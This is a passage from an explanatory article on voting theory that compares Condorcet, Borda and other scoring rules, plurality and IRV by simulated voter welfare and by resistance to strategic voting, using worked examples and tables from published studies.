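In the first kind, each voter's utilities are an independent draw from one common distribution. That distribution must have a finite variance, and for every pair of candidates the mean and median utility gaps must be nonzero and have the same sign. A multivariate normal distribution qualifies if every candidate has a different mean. One voter's utilities for different candidates may be correlated, so the model can include voters who like or dislike whole groups of candidates.

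Pivato also gives a bound on how often a finite electorate fails. In his example, with 7 candidates and 10,000 voters, the probability of failure is at most 2.5%. The example assumes that the standard deviation is about three times the mean gap even for the most closely matched pair. Closer pairs need more voters, because the main term in the bound grows with the square of this ratio. If the ratio were 100, 10,000 voters would be too few for the bound to guarantee anything. The guarantee is therefore weakest when two candidates are nearly equal, but choosing the wrong one then reduces the voters' welfare only slightly.

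The second kind is a Euclidean electorate in which loss is a convex, increasing function of distance. Here Pivato assumes that average loss is lowest at a single point and depends only on distance from that point. Every line or plane that halves the electorate must pass through this point, and no two candidates may be equally far from it. If loss is squared distance, every normal distribution of voters qualifies, including a stretched one. Round distributions qualify with any strictly convex loss for which the average exists.

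Impartial culture doesn't meet the conditions of Pivato's theorem, because the mean utility gap between any two candidates is zero. Pivato remarks that in a large population of this kind, all the candidates have roughly the same average utility, so any voting rule is more or less superfluous. His theorem therefore doesn't explain maximin's efficiency of a little over 90% in Pierczyński and Szufa's impartial-culture elections.

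Pivato writes that, in general, electing Condorcet winners has no connection with welfare, and that only data can show which distributions describe real voters. For electorates that are nearly reasonable, where a cycle may occur, he suggests the Copeland rule, which scores each candidate by one-to-one wins minus losses. If majority errors are rare, independent, and mostly between candidates of similar welfare, the Copeland winner should have the highest welfare, or close to it. He leaves this for future research and offers no comparable argument for maximin or Schulze.

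### What the simulations found

Theorems about very large electorates don't settle what happens with a hundred voters, so simulations are useful here. The largest simulation study, *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2025), returns to Merrill's work and compares 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters, using nearly a million hours of processor time. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) describes the study's electorates as several Euclidean models with varying numbers of dimensions. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations, Condorcet and Borda methods achieved the highest expected social utility, and plurality and IRV did significantly worse.

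Holliday and Pacuit's measure puts each election's result on a common scale before averaging, whereas welfare efficiency averages first and divides afterwards. An election among nearly identical candidates therefore counts as much as one in which the choice matters a great deal. Their percentages can't be compared directly with Merrill's, but the broad ranking is what the geometry would predict. Borda methods also did well, so the study supports the claim that Condorcet rules are nearly the best, but not that they are the only good choice.

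Darlington makes the stronger claim, based on simulations, that maximin is the best rule for most elections of a chief executive. In one simulation, he compared 13 rules in 100,000 elections, each with 100 voters and 10 candidates drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. He judged winners by centrality, or closeness to the voters' average position. The table shows how often maximin's winner was more central than another rule's, and how often the reverse happened.

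| Compared with | Maximin's winner more central | Other winner more central |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 2,433 | 6,835 |
| Black's rule | 317 | 252 |
| Coombs | 8,059 | 2,558 |
| Plurality | 68,271 | 2,118 |

Under range voting, voters rate every candidate on a numerical scale, and the candidate with the highest average wins. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. The Coombs rule works like IRV, but each round eliminates the candidate ranked last by the most voters.

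The first row is the most informative about welfare, though Darlington doesn't use it that way. He set each voter's rating of a candidate at 10 minus the distance between them and had every voter report it honestly. The range winner is therefore the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters, who is also the best candidate by summed utility if loss equals distance. Maximin and range voting had different results in 9,268 elections, so maximin elected the best candidate in about 91% of all elections. In roughly a quarter of the disagreements, maximin's winner was the more central of the two, which suggests many of these were close calls. Darlington dismisses range voting's victory because real voters don't know their exact distance from each candidate and because he considers the rule very easy to manipulate.

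Plurality and maximin elected different candidates in 70% of the elections, and maximin's winner was the more central in 97% of those. Darlington's earlier paper, *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), includes a similar test with 75 voters, in which plurality elected the most central candidate 34% as often as maximin did.

His evidence that maximin beats Schulze is weaker than it looks, because he counts a tie as a failure. He gave maximin a tie-breaker but knew of none for Schulze. In another experiment, he took elections with a majority cycle, repeatedly moved each voter slightly, and recorded who became the Condorcet winner. Maximin had picked 73,017 of 100,000 such winners, and Schulze 67,965. But Schulze had picked the wrong candidate less often (21,878 times against 26,981) and had tied in 10,157 cases, against two for maximin. If half of Schulze's ties had gone to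 the right candidate, the two rules would have been almost level.

Darlington anticipated this objection and ran three million more elections, ignoring those in which Schulze produced a tie. Maximin still led, 743 to 633, or 54% of the decisive cases. That share is well below the 76% to 82% in his studies of disturbed electorates, where ties also counted against Schulze. A lead of 110 in three million elections has no practical effect on average welfare.

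In a later revision, Darlington recommends applying maximin only within the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. This nearly always gives the same winner as ordinary maximin, but it rules out a result like D's victory in the 99-voter election, since A, B and C all beat D.

In *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) counted how often each of 14 rules chose the best candidate in simulated elections. They used a spatial model that can generate data with the same statistical structure as data from actual elections. Black's rule, another Condorcet rule, tended to do better than the others, especially with few voters. Plurality was in the bottom group, especially with many voters, along with anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, and Bucklin, which counts first places, then adds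 second places, and so on until someone has a majority.

Black's rule differs from maximin only when there is no Condorcet winner. Small samples of voters produce more cycles, so a good fallback matters more in small electorates, which may be why Black's rule had its clearest advantage there. In Darlington's centrality test, maximin was slightly ahead of Black's rule, but the two rules differed in only 569 of the 100,000 elections. The choice between Condorcet rules seems to matter very little for welfare in these models. Nearly all of their advantage over plurality comes from electing the Condorcet winner when there is one.

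### Skewed electorates and the shape of the loss

Most of these electorates are symmetric by design, and symmetry makes the Condorcet winner the best candidate. A fair test must also include lopsided electorates. Suppose 51 voters are at position 0 and 49 are at position 1, with one candidate at 0 and another at 0.5. The majority elects the candidate at 0.

| | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at 0.5 |
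|---|---|---|
| Votes | 51 | 49 |
| Total loss, if loss equals distance | 49 | 50 |
| Total loss, if loss equals squared distance | 49 | 25 |

The majority's choice leaves the voters with slightly less total loss than the alternative if loss equals distance, but almost twice as much if loss equals squared distance, because squaring gives long distances more weight. With squared distance, electing the candidate at 0.5 would raise the loss of each voter at 0 by only 0.25 and lower the loss of each voter at 1 by 0.75.

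A slight curvature in the loss function changes which candidate is better. If loss is distance raised to the power p, the candidate at 0 always has a total loss of 49, and the other has 100 × 0.5^p. The two are equal when p is about 1.03, and above that the other candidate has the lower loss. The ballots are the same for every p, so the result of a rule that uses only rankings can't depend on p.

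Even with plain distance, the majority can elect the worse candidate. The median voter's position has the smallest total distance to the voters of any point on the line, but there may be no candidate there. If the same voters choose between candidates at −0.1 and 0.15, the candidate at −0.1 is closer to the 51 voters and wins. The winner's total distance is 59, against 49.3 for the loser, because the winner is on the far side of the majority from the other voters.

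Defenders of Condorcet rules can reply that this electorate is close to the worst possible. The gap between its mean (0.49) and its median (0) is 98% of a standard deviation, and the maximum for any distribution is 100%. An exponential distribution of voters is less extreme and gives a better idea of how much welfare is usually at stake. It is still heavily skewed, with a median of 0.69, a mean of 1, and 63% of voters below the mean. If very many candidates are drawn from the same distribution, there is one near every position where voters are common. A Condorcet rule then elects a candidate at the median, while which candidate is best depends on the loss function.

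If a voter's loss equals their distance from the winner, the best position is the median, and the Condorcet winner's welfare efficiency is 100%. Efficiency falls to 91% with squared distance and to 78% with cubed distance, which gives even more weight to voters far from the winner. In the latter two cases, the Condorcet winner is no longer the best candidate but still achieves most of the gain over a random pick.

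For squared distance, when candidates are this numerous and follow the same distribution as the voters, the efficiency of electing someone at the median is 1 − (d/s)², where d is the gap between mean and median and s is the standard deviation. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation loses 1% of the available gain, and a gap of three tenths loses 9%. In a distribution with a single peak, the gap is never more than about 0.77 standard deviations, so the efficiency can't fall below 40%. Two distant camps of almost equal size, as in the first example, can push it much lower. This calculation covers only one dimension and doesn't apply to small fields, where it is a matter of chance whether any candidate is near the mean.

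Skewness could also harm Condorcet rules by creating cycles, but in Darlington's simulations it seldom did. He drew voters and candidates from a symmetric two-dimensional distribution and then stretched their positions into a skewed, log-normal one. About one election in 250 had a Condorcet winner before the change and none after it. The test didn't measure welfare, so it can't show whether the remaining Condorcet winners were still the best candidates.

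Krishna and Morgan (2012) give an economic reply in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*. They accept that majority rule follows the median voter, whereas a planner maximising total welfare would follow the mean. But they prove that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, turnout in large elections adjusts until majority rule picks what the planner would. People with more at stake are more willing to make that effort. With squared losses in the 51–49 example, those people are the 49 voters at position 1, so they would turn out at a higher rate and could outvote the majority. The simulations of Condorcet rules leave this effect out because every simulated voter casts a ballot.

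## The case that positional scoring rules maximise expected welfare

Ranked ballots contain some evidence of how strongly voters feel, although they don't record it directly. A voter who ranks A first and B last probably cares more about the difference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other. Positional scoring rules use this evidence, and under two assumptions one of them gives the highest expected welfare of any rule for ranked ballots.

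### From utilities to points

Suppose each voter's utilities are an independent draw from one distribution. Suppose also that this distribution favours no candidate, so that exchanging any two candidates' names would leave it unchanged. The proof below is essentially the one in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011).

1. Take any set of ballots. A candidate's expected summed utility, given those ballots, is the sum of what each voter can expect from that candidate.
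2. Since voters are independent, nobody else's ballot carries information about a given voter's utilities. Each term in the sum therefore depends on one ballot only.
3. Since no candidate is favoured in advance, the candidate's name doesn't matter, only the place on that ballot. Let s₁ be the expected utility of a voter's first choice, s₂ that of the second choice, and so on.
4. A candidate's expected summed utility is therefore s₁ for every first place, plus s₂ for every second place, and so on down the ballot. Electing the candidate with the highest total is a positional scoring rule with s₁, s₂, … as its points.
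5. For every possible set of ballots, this rule elects a candidate whose expected summed utility is the highest. Any other rule that uses only rankings elects someone with the same expectation or a lower one, so it can't do better on average. Adding a lottery doesn't help, because an average over candidates can't exceed the best of them.

The result holds for any number of voters and candidates. With two candidates, the rule is a majority vote whatever the distribution of utilities. With three or more, the points depend on that distribution, which can't be determined from rankings alone.

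### Three candidates, two sets of points

Suppose each of a voter's three utilities is uniform between 0 and 1. Three random values divide that interval into four pieces with the same expected length, so the lowest utility is 1/4 on average, the middle one 1/2 and the highest 3/4. Adding a constant to all the scores a voter gives, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the winner. Scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 are therefore equivalent to 2, 1 and 0, which is Borda's rule.

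Suppose instead that utilities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Low values are then common and high ones rare, as when voters are lukewarm about most candidates and occasionally enthusiastic about one. The lowest of three such values averages 1/3, the middle one is on average 1/2 higher, and the highest is on average 1 higher again. The expected utilities for first, second and third place are therefore 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3, which are equivalent to scores of 1, 1/3 and 0. Second place now scores a third as much as first place instead of half, so the rule is closer to plurality.

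The two sets of points can elect different candidates. Suppose 63 voters rank the candidates ABC and 37 rank them BCA.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Expected summed utility, uniform | 56.5 | 59.25 | 34.25 |
| Expected summed utility, exponential | 127.8 | 120.3 | 51.8 |

Sixty-three voters rank the candidates ABC and 37 rank them BCA, so A is both the Condorcet winner and the plurality winner. With uniform utilities, B still has higher expected welfare, because A's supporters rank B second while B's supporters rank A last. With exponential utilities, the expected gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, and A has higher expected welfare. A is the better choice if more than two thirds of voters rank ABC in the uniform case, or more than 60% in the exponential case. A Condorcet rule elects A with a bare majority in both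 cases.

### Weber's formulas for large electorates

Weber had worked out much of the uniform case in the 1970s. He compared voting systems by their effectiveness, which is welfare efficiency in the limit of a very large electorate. According to the passages that endolith transcribed, with m candidates the effectiveness is

- plurality: √(3m) / (m+1)
- Borda: √(m / (m+1)).

Each formula is the correlation between the points a ballot gives a candidate and the voter's utility for that candidate minus the voter's average utility for all the candidates. Weber also examined a system in which voters give one point to every candidate in the top half of their ranking.

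| Candidates | Plurality | Vote for half | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 4 | 69.28% | 80.00% | 89.44% |
| 6 | 60.61% | 81.32% | 92.58% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 82.99% | 95.35% |
| Limit | 0% | 86.60% | 100% |

When utilities are uniformly distributed, a candidate's rank on a ballot indicates the voter's utility more precisely as the number of candidates grows. A candidate ranked 30th out of 100, for example, almost certainly has a utility near 0.7. The effectiveness of Borda's rule therefore approaches 100%, because it uses every rank, while that of plurality tends to zero, because it uses only the first.

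The limits are already good approximations with a few dozen voters. In Weber's calculation for 30 voters and three candidates, a random pick has an expected summed utility of 15, the plurality winner 16.02 and the Borda winner 16.16. The best candidate would average about 16.34, so plurality achieves 76% of the possible gain over a random pick and Borda 87%.

One of Weber's systems beats Borda when there are three candidates, with an effectiveness of 87.50%. Each voter votes either for their favourite candidate or against their least favourite. This choice reveals whether the middle candidate's utility to the voter is closer to that of the top or the bottom candidate. A ranking doesn't contain that information, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. With four candidates, Borda is well ahead of this system, and Weber concluded that with many candidates Borda is essentially as effective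 as any voting system can be.

### How the best points depend on the utilities

Weber looked for the best rule only among scoring rules and their close relatives, and assumed uniform utilities and very many voters. Apesteguia and colleagues removed all three restrictions but still assumed that a voter's utilities for different candidates are independent. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) showed in *Optimal social choice functions* that independence isn't necessary. Some voters may have high utilities for all candidates and others low ones, as long as the pattern doesn't single out particular candidates.

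Their proof instead uses a theorem by the economist Peyton Young. Young showed that scoring rules are the only continuous and consistent rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Continuity means that a large enough group with a clear winner outweighs any fixed group added to it. Consistency means that if two groups of voters, counted separately, both elect A, then A also wins when they vote together. Expected summed utility is consistent because the combined group's total is the sum of the two groups' totals.

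Apesteguia and colleagues also describe how the best points depend on the shape of the utility distribution. If high utilities are more common than low ones, a voter's top choices tend to have similar utilities and the larger differences are near the bottom of the ballot, so the best rule leans towards anti-plurality. If low utilities are more common, as in the exponential case, it leans towards plurality. With a bell-shaped distribution, the choices in the middle of the ballot have similar utilities, and the points change fastest at both ends. With polarised utilities, which are mostly very high or very low, the points change fastest in the middle.

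These adjustments can be small. For normally distributed utilities and seven candidates, Pivato calculated the best points on a scale from 1 to −1 as 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1. Borda's points on the same scale are 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1. In a large impartial-culture electorate, a scoring rule's share of the best rule's gain equals the correlation between its points and the best rule's points. Borda therefore achieves 99.6% of the gain in this case.

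The points also depend on how welfare is defined. With three candidates and uniform utilities, a second place is worth 1/2 of a first place when welfare is the sum of voters' utilities. Apesteguia and colleagues approximate its value as 3/4 of a first place when welfare is the utility of the worst-off voter, and 1/4 when it is the utility of the best-off voter.

### Binomial voting

Nobody knows the distribution of utilities in a real electorate, and Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023), prove that no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best expected welfare for every distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. They propose a scoring rule whose guarantee depends on the distribution's median, though the rule can be used without knowing the median.

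Binomial voting gives the candidate in place k one point for each way of choosing at least k items from m, where m is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the points from first place to last are 1023, 1013, 968, 848, 638, 386, 176, 56, 11 and 1. If a voter's utilities are m independent draws, each with an even chance of being above the median, then dividing the points for place k by 2 to the power m gives the probability that the candidate in that place is above the median. The winner is therefore the candidate with the largest expected number of voters who rate them above the median. With three candidates, the points are 7, 4 and 1, which are evenly spaced, so the rule is again equivalent to Borda's.

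The winner's expected summed utility is guaranteed to be at least ν/2 times the highest that any ranking rule could achieve, where ν is the median. Averaged over the candidates, at least half of the n voters are expected to have a utility of ν or more. The winner is therefore expected to have at least n/2 such voters and a total utility of at least nν/2. No candidate's total can exceed n, so the winner's expected total is at least ν/2 times the highest possible.

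This guarantee is weak. A candidate picked by lot also meets it, because the mean of any such distribution is at least half its median. With uniform utilities, binomial voting guarantees a quarter of the best expected welfare, while a random pick always has at least half. If the three quartiles of the distribution are known, a modified rule raises the guarantee to a quarter of their sum, or 37.5% in the uniform case, which is still below the random pick. Binomial voting usually does far better than its guarantee, but the theorem alone is no reason to prefer it to Borda. Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that Borda remains nearly optimal for every distribution sufficiently close to uniform. Not every rule that is optimal for another distribution is robust in this way.

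### What Condorcet rules discard

In a head-to-head contest between A and B, a ballot that ranks A just above B counts the same as one that ranks A first and B last. With ten candidates and uniform utilities, the expected utility gap between A and B is 1/11 on the first ballot and 9/11 on the second. The following 11 ballots show how ignoring this difference can lead a Condorcet rule to elect a candidate who does not maximise expected welfare.

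| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so every Condorcet rule elects B. All six voters who prefer B to A rank them next to each other, but two of the five who prefer A put C in between. A has five first places and four second places, B has four first and five second, and each has two last places. Any scoring rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second elects A. A therefore has the higher expected summed utility under every distribution that meets the theorem's conditions, unless voters are always indifferent between their first and second choices.

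A candidate's pairwise vote counts add up to their Borda score, so together the counts contain some of the missing information. Maximin uses only the candidate's worst count and so loses most of the information in the sum.

In impartial culture, the loss is modest. With ten candidates and uniform utilities, each Borda point is worth 1/11 of a unit of expected utility, where one unit is the difference between the lowest and highest utility a voter can have. The best possible gain over a random pick in Pierczyński and Szufa's elections is about 4.3 units. Maximin gained 4.0 and 3.9 units in the two runs, so its total loss across the electorate was between 0.25 and 0.4 units. Plurality gained 2.4 units in the main run, a loss of nearly two units.

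How the rules compare depends on the distribution of utilities behind the rankings. For ten candidates, the table shows each rule's welfare gain over a random pick, as a share of the gain from the scoring rule with the best points for that distribution. The figures for scoring rules are correlations for a very large electorate, while those for maximin start from the simulated elections with 101 voters. With many voters and rankings from impartial culture, the head-to-head counts add no information about a candidate's utility beyond the Borda score, so multiplying maximin's share of the gain in Borda welfare by Borda's 93% gives its share in the exponential case.

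| Rule | Uniform utilities | Exponential utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100% | 93% |
| Binomial voting | 97% | 88% |
| Maximin | 91–94% | 85–88% |
| Plurality | 52% | 76% |

Maximin's lead over plurality shrinks from about 40 percentage points to about 10, although the rankings have the same distribution in both columns. If voters cared almost only about whether their first choice won, plurality would be close to the best rule and maximin would achieve only about half of plurality's gain. Borda welfare excludes this possibility because it assumes that each step down a voter's ranking loses the same amount of welfare.

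### Why spatial electorates break the theorem

The main objection is that the theorem's two assumptions can't both hold in a typical Euclidean electorate. If the candidates' positions are fixed, voters can be independent, but a central candidate is favoured in advance. If the positions are random and unknown, the candidates are alike in advance, but the voters are no longer independent because all their utilities depend on the same positions. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because one person's ballot gives information about where the candidates are, and so about everyone else's utilities.

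An example with voters spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 shows how this can mislead Borda's rule.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Borda score, per 100 voters | 160.5 | 170.5 | 148.5 | 120.5 |
| Average distance from voters | 0.2525 | 0.2600 | 0.2644 | 0.2696 |

A is the most central candidate, beats every rival head to head and is the best candidate if loss equals distance. But B has the highest Borda score. Some voters just to the right of the centre rank the candidates B, C, D, A, so each of their ballots gives B three more points than A. Under the theorem's assumptions, having two candidates ranked between B and A would be evidence of a strong preference. Here C and D are almost in the same place as B, and these voters prefer B to A only slightly. B, C and D are next to one another on nearly every ballot, and a rule that considered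 all the ballots together could take this into account, but a scoring rule can't because it counts each ballot separately.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is restrictive and that impartial culture is unrealistic. As an alternative, they propose learning the points from a sample of elections with known utilities, which doesn't require voters to be independent. In tests on simulated preferences and one real data set, the learned points and Borda's both lost very little welfare. Learning improves the choice of points but is still limited to scoring rules, so it can't show that a scoring rule is better than a Condorcet rule in a spatial electorate.

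Pivato's defence is more general. It allows any set of rankings, including one in which some candidates are much more popular than others. He assumes that each voter's utilities are random draws from a common distribution, sorted to match that voter's ranking and independent of everyone else's. Voters may also differ in how much their utilities count, provided these differences are independent too. Pivato proves that in a large enough electorate, the scoring rule with the right points almost certainly elects a candidate whose average utility per voter is as close as desired to the best candidate's. Under mild conditions, halving the allowed gap in average utility requires at most about four times as many voters for the same guarantee. With three candidates and any symmetric distribution, the right points are Borda's.

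The earlier theorem, by Apesteguia and colleagues, showed that a scoring rule is better on average than any other ranking rule. *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (Pivato 2016) shows instead that a scoring rule approaches perfect agreement with the utilitarian choice. This result also answers part of the objection, because it does not require the rankings to come from impartial culture and so allows an electorate with a clear favourite or two hostile camps.

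The answer doesn't extend to the four candidates on the line. Pivato's model still assumes that the gap between two places on a ballot doesn't depend on which candidates hold them or on the voter's ranking. In the example, the gap between B and C is at most 0.02 for every voter, wherever the voter ranks them. Adding voters to the same line leaves the proportions unchanged, so Borda's rule would still elect B however large the electorate became. B is on average 0.0075 farther from each voter than the best candidate, a difference of about 3% of the distance to A. Errors of this size are compatible with Holliday and Pacuit's finding that Borda methods, like Condorcet methods, were among the best in spatial electorates.

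## The case that good rules differ little and strategic voting should decide

Condorcet and Borda methods both came out near the top of Holliday and Pacuit's simulations, so the choice between them may make little difference to welfare. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, argue that the same is true of most rules. They find that when voters are sincere, a few rules such as plurality lag behind and the rest elect the best candidate about equally often. They would choose among the rest by how often voters could gain from misreporting their preferences. They add that welfare figures for an easily manipulated rule are hard to trust, because they assume honest ballots, which the rule gives voters reason not to cast.

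### Fifty-four rules and three candidates

Green-Armytage and colleagues scored 54 voting rules on efficiency and resistance. Efficiency is how often a rule elects the candidate with the highest summed utility when everyone votes sincerely. Resistance is the share of elections in which no group of voters could change their ballots to elect someone they all prefer to the sincere winner. All the elections had three candidates, mainly because searching for successful manipulations is much harder with more candidates.

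The voters came from six sources:

- the Politbarometer, a German survey in which respondents rate politicians on a scale. Every trio of politicians in 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 made one election, 126,637 in all.
- the American National Election Studies, a US survey with similar ratings, which gave 847 elections
- a Euclidean electorate in one dimension, with normally distributed voters and candidates
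- the same model in eight dimensions
- impartial culture, with normally distributed utilities
- impartial anonymous culture, in which every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

The last four had 99 voters and 30,000 elections each. These are the scores from the German survey for the main rules and two extremes:

| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
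| Plurality | 90.27% | 77.49% |
| IRV | 94.45% | 98.04% |
| Maximin | 95.19% | 84.61% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.16% | 98.04% |
| Borda | 95.42% | 62.26% |
| Range voting | 100% | 18.14% |
| Random dictator | 51.81% | 100% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise. Random dictator picks one ballot at random and elects its first choice. Range voting gets a perfect efficiency score because the voters' ratings serve as their utilities and sincere voters report them. Schulze has no separate row because it always elects the same candidate as maximin when there are three candidates.

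Borda scores a quarter of a percentage point higher than Condorcet-Hare on efficiency but 36 points lower on resistance to strategic voting. Maximin scores 0.03 points higher than Condorcet-Hare on efficiency and 13 points lower on resistance. Green-Armytage and colleagues therefore recommend Condorcet-Hare to anyone who cares about both.

How similar the efficiency scores look depends partly on how one reads them. Plurality elects the wrong candidate in 9.7% of these elections and maximin in 4.8%, so plurality errs twice as often. IRV errs in 5.6%, about 15% more often than maximin. The differences among maximin, Condorcet-Hare and Borda are tiny on any reading. They are also less certain than they would be with 126,637 independent elections, because elections from the same survey share most of their voters and many of their politicians.

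### The other electorates

Across all 54 rules, the efficiency scores from the US survey correlate with the German scores at 0.95, and those from the eight-dimensional model at 0.99. The correlation is 0.86 for impartial anonymous culture, 0.84 for impartial culture and only 0.59 for the one-dimensional model. In the one-dimensional model, every Condorcet rule has the same efficiency and every scoring rule does worse. In each of the other five electorates, a scoring rule has the highest efficiency of any ranked rule, though in the US survey it ties with two rules of other kinds.

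In impartial culture, even good rules often fail to elect the best candidate. For a very large electorate with normally distributed utilities, a calculation from the correlation between points and utilities shows plurality electing the best candidate about 66% of the time and Borda about 74%, compared with 33% for a random pick.

Resistance to strategic voting varies much more. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, had measured how often voters could manipulate plurality, IRV, maximin and Borda in four similar electorates. The last four rows below show his figures subtracted from 100%. IRV and Condorcet-Hare share a column because Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the two methods are equally resistant with three candidates.

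| Electorate | Plurality | IRV and Condorcet-Hare | Maximin | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German survey | 77% | 98% | 85% | 62% |
| US survey | 71% | 97% | 72% | 45% |
| Eight dimensions | 79% | 98% | 80% | 57% |
| One dimension | 72% | 83% | 85% | 49% |
| Impartial culture | 5% | 84% | 5% | 1% |

Impartial anonymous culture is missing from the table, but its resistance scores across the 54 rules correlate at 0.97 or more with those from both surveys and the eight-dimensional model. IRV scores much higher than maximin everywhere except on the line, where maximin is slightly ahead. Scores are low under impartial culture because its elections are nearly tied, so a small change in the ballots can reverse a result, and about half the voters prefer any given loser to the winner.

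IRV's resistance to strategic voting carries over to Condorcet-Hare with any number of candidates. Suppose A wins under IRV and no group of voters can elect someone they prefer by voting strategically.

1. No majority prefers another candidate B to A. If one did, its members could elect B under IRV by all ranking B first.
2. No candidate other than A can therefore be the Condorcet winner. Either A is, or nobody is and the IRV result stands, so A also wins under Condorcet-Hare.
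3. The voters who prefer B to A already rank B higher, and they are not a majority. No change to their ballots can make B beat A one to one, so they can't make B the Condorcet winner. By assumption, they can't make B the IRV winner either.

If voters can't manipulate an election under IRV, they can't manipulate it under Condorcet-Hare either. Similarly, adding a first step that elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, to plurality, Borda or most other familiar rules never lets voters manipulate an election they couldn't manipulate before.

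### Compromising and burying

Two simple kinds of strategic voting account for most opportunities. Voters compromise when they move a candidate up their ballots to help that candidate win, as when supporters of a minor party vote for the less bad of two major ones. They bury a candidate when they move a dangerous rival down their ballots to stop the rival from winning. Green-Armytage illustrates both with an electorate like this one:

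| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | A, B, C |
| 24 | B, A, C |
| 24 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, B, A |

Suppose each voter's first choice has a utility of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0. The summed utilities are then 61 for A, 74 for B and 15 for C.

Under plurality, A wins with 49 sincere votes. If C's three supporters compromise and vote for B, B wins with 51, and total utility rises from 61 to 74.

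Under maximin, B wins if everyone votes sincerely, because B beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 97 to 3. Suppose A's 49 supporters instead bury B by ranking the candidates A, C, B. Then C beats B by 52 to 48, B still beats A by 51 to 49, and A beats C by 73 to 27. The maximin scores are 49 for A, 48 for B and 27 for C, so A wins and summed utility falls from 74 to 61.

The plot needs almost all 49 voters to take part. If one stays sincere, A and B tie. Under Borda, any 27 of them would be enough, which helps explain why Borda's resistance is so low. The plot can also backfire. If the 24 voters who rank B, A, C retaliate by burying A, C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48. C becomes the Condorcet winner on the ballots, with a summed utility of 15 and only three real supporters.

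Burying would achieve nothing under IRV. The count eliminates C first, and B wins by 51 to 49 without any use of the second choices of A's supporters. More generally, IRV uses a ballot's rankings below A only after eliminating A, when hurting B can no longer help A.

In Green-Armytage's simulations with three candidates, four dimensions and 99 voters, compromising could change the result in 20% of elections under plurality, 12% under Borda, 2% under IRV and 0.3% under maximin. Burying could change it in 29% of elections under Borda and 15% under maximin. Maximin is therefore vulnerable almost only to burying. Compromising can't succeed under maximin when there is a sincere Condorcet winner, because everyone who prefers a challenger already ranks the challenger above the winner.

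### Whether burying pays

These figures count elections in which a group with complete information and perfect coordination could succeed while everybody else votes sincerely. They do not measure how often voters would try, or what would happen if they guessed wrong. In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) instead gave their simulated voters noisy polls and simple strategies.

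Wolk and colleagues use Euclidean electorates with unevenly distributed voters. Their program creates issue dimensions of decreasing importance and groups related ones. Within each group of issues, it sorts the voters into clusters, each with its own average position and spread. Two voters can belong to the same cluster on one group of issues and to different clusters on another. Wolk and colleagues chose this design because they think impartial culture produces too many majority cycles and a single normal distribution produces too few.

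They measured results by Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, which uses the same scale as welfare efficiency. The main comparison used 10,000 electorates with six candidates and 5,001 voters. Smith/Minimax and STAR had the highest satisfaction of all the rules tested, which included plurality and IRV. Smith/Minimax is the version of maximin that Darlington came to recommend, and it always elects someone from the leading group. Under STAR, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the majority chooses between the two candidates with the highest totals. Wolk directs an organisation that campaigns for some of the rules in the study. Quinn's early work on the model preceded serious activism for STAR and was the basis for it, and he had expected the results to favour a different family of rules.

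For strategic voting, each voter starts from a poll with random error and gives every candidate the score

p × (u − E),

where p is the candidate's estimated chance of winning, u is the voter's utility for the candidate, and E is the utility the voter expects from the election as a whole. Under plurality, the vote goes to the candidate with the highest score. Under Smith/Minimax, voters rank the candidates by score. A favourite with no chance scores close to zero and so falls below an acceptable frontrunner, which is compromising. A hopeless candidate whom the voter detests also scores close to zero and so rises above a disliked frontrunner, which is burying. Under IRV, voters rank the candidates with negative scores honestly, since burying is pointless there.

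Under plurality, this strategy helped the voters who used it and raised voter satisfaction. Under IRV and Smith/Minimax, voters did better by voting honestly. Wolk and colleagues then tested more targeted strategies on a scale where 100% means a tactical vote is certain to replace an average candidate with the voter's favourite. Putting a viable ally ahead of one's real favourite scored 14% under plurality and 3% under IRV. Under Smith/Minimax, every strategy they tried hurt the voters who used it, on average.

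That result weakens the case for choosing between maximin and Condorcet-Hare by their resistance to strategic voting. Even if a rule is open to manipulation in 15% of elections, voters who try it without knowing which elections those are can end up worse off than if they had voted honestly. But the test covers only a few strategies. A faction with good polls might bury a rival only when the polls suggested it would work, and a simulation that applies the strategy more widely would underestimate what such a faction could gain.

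### When strategic voting raises welfare

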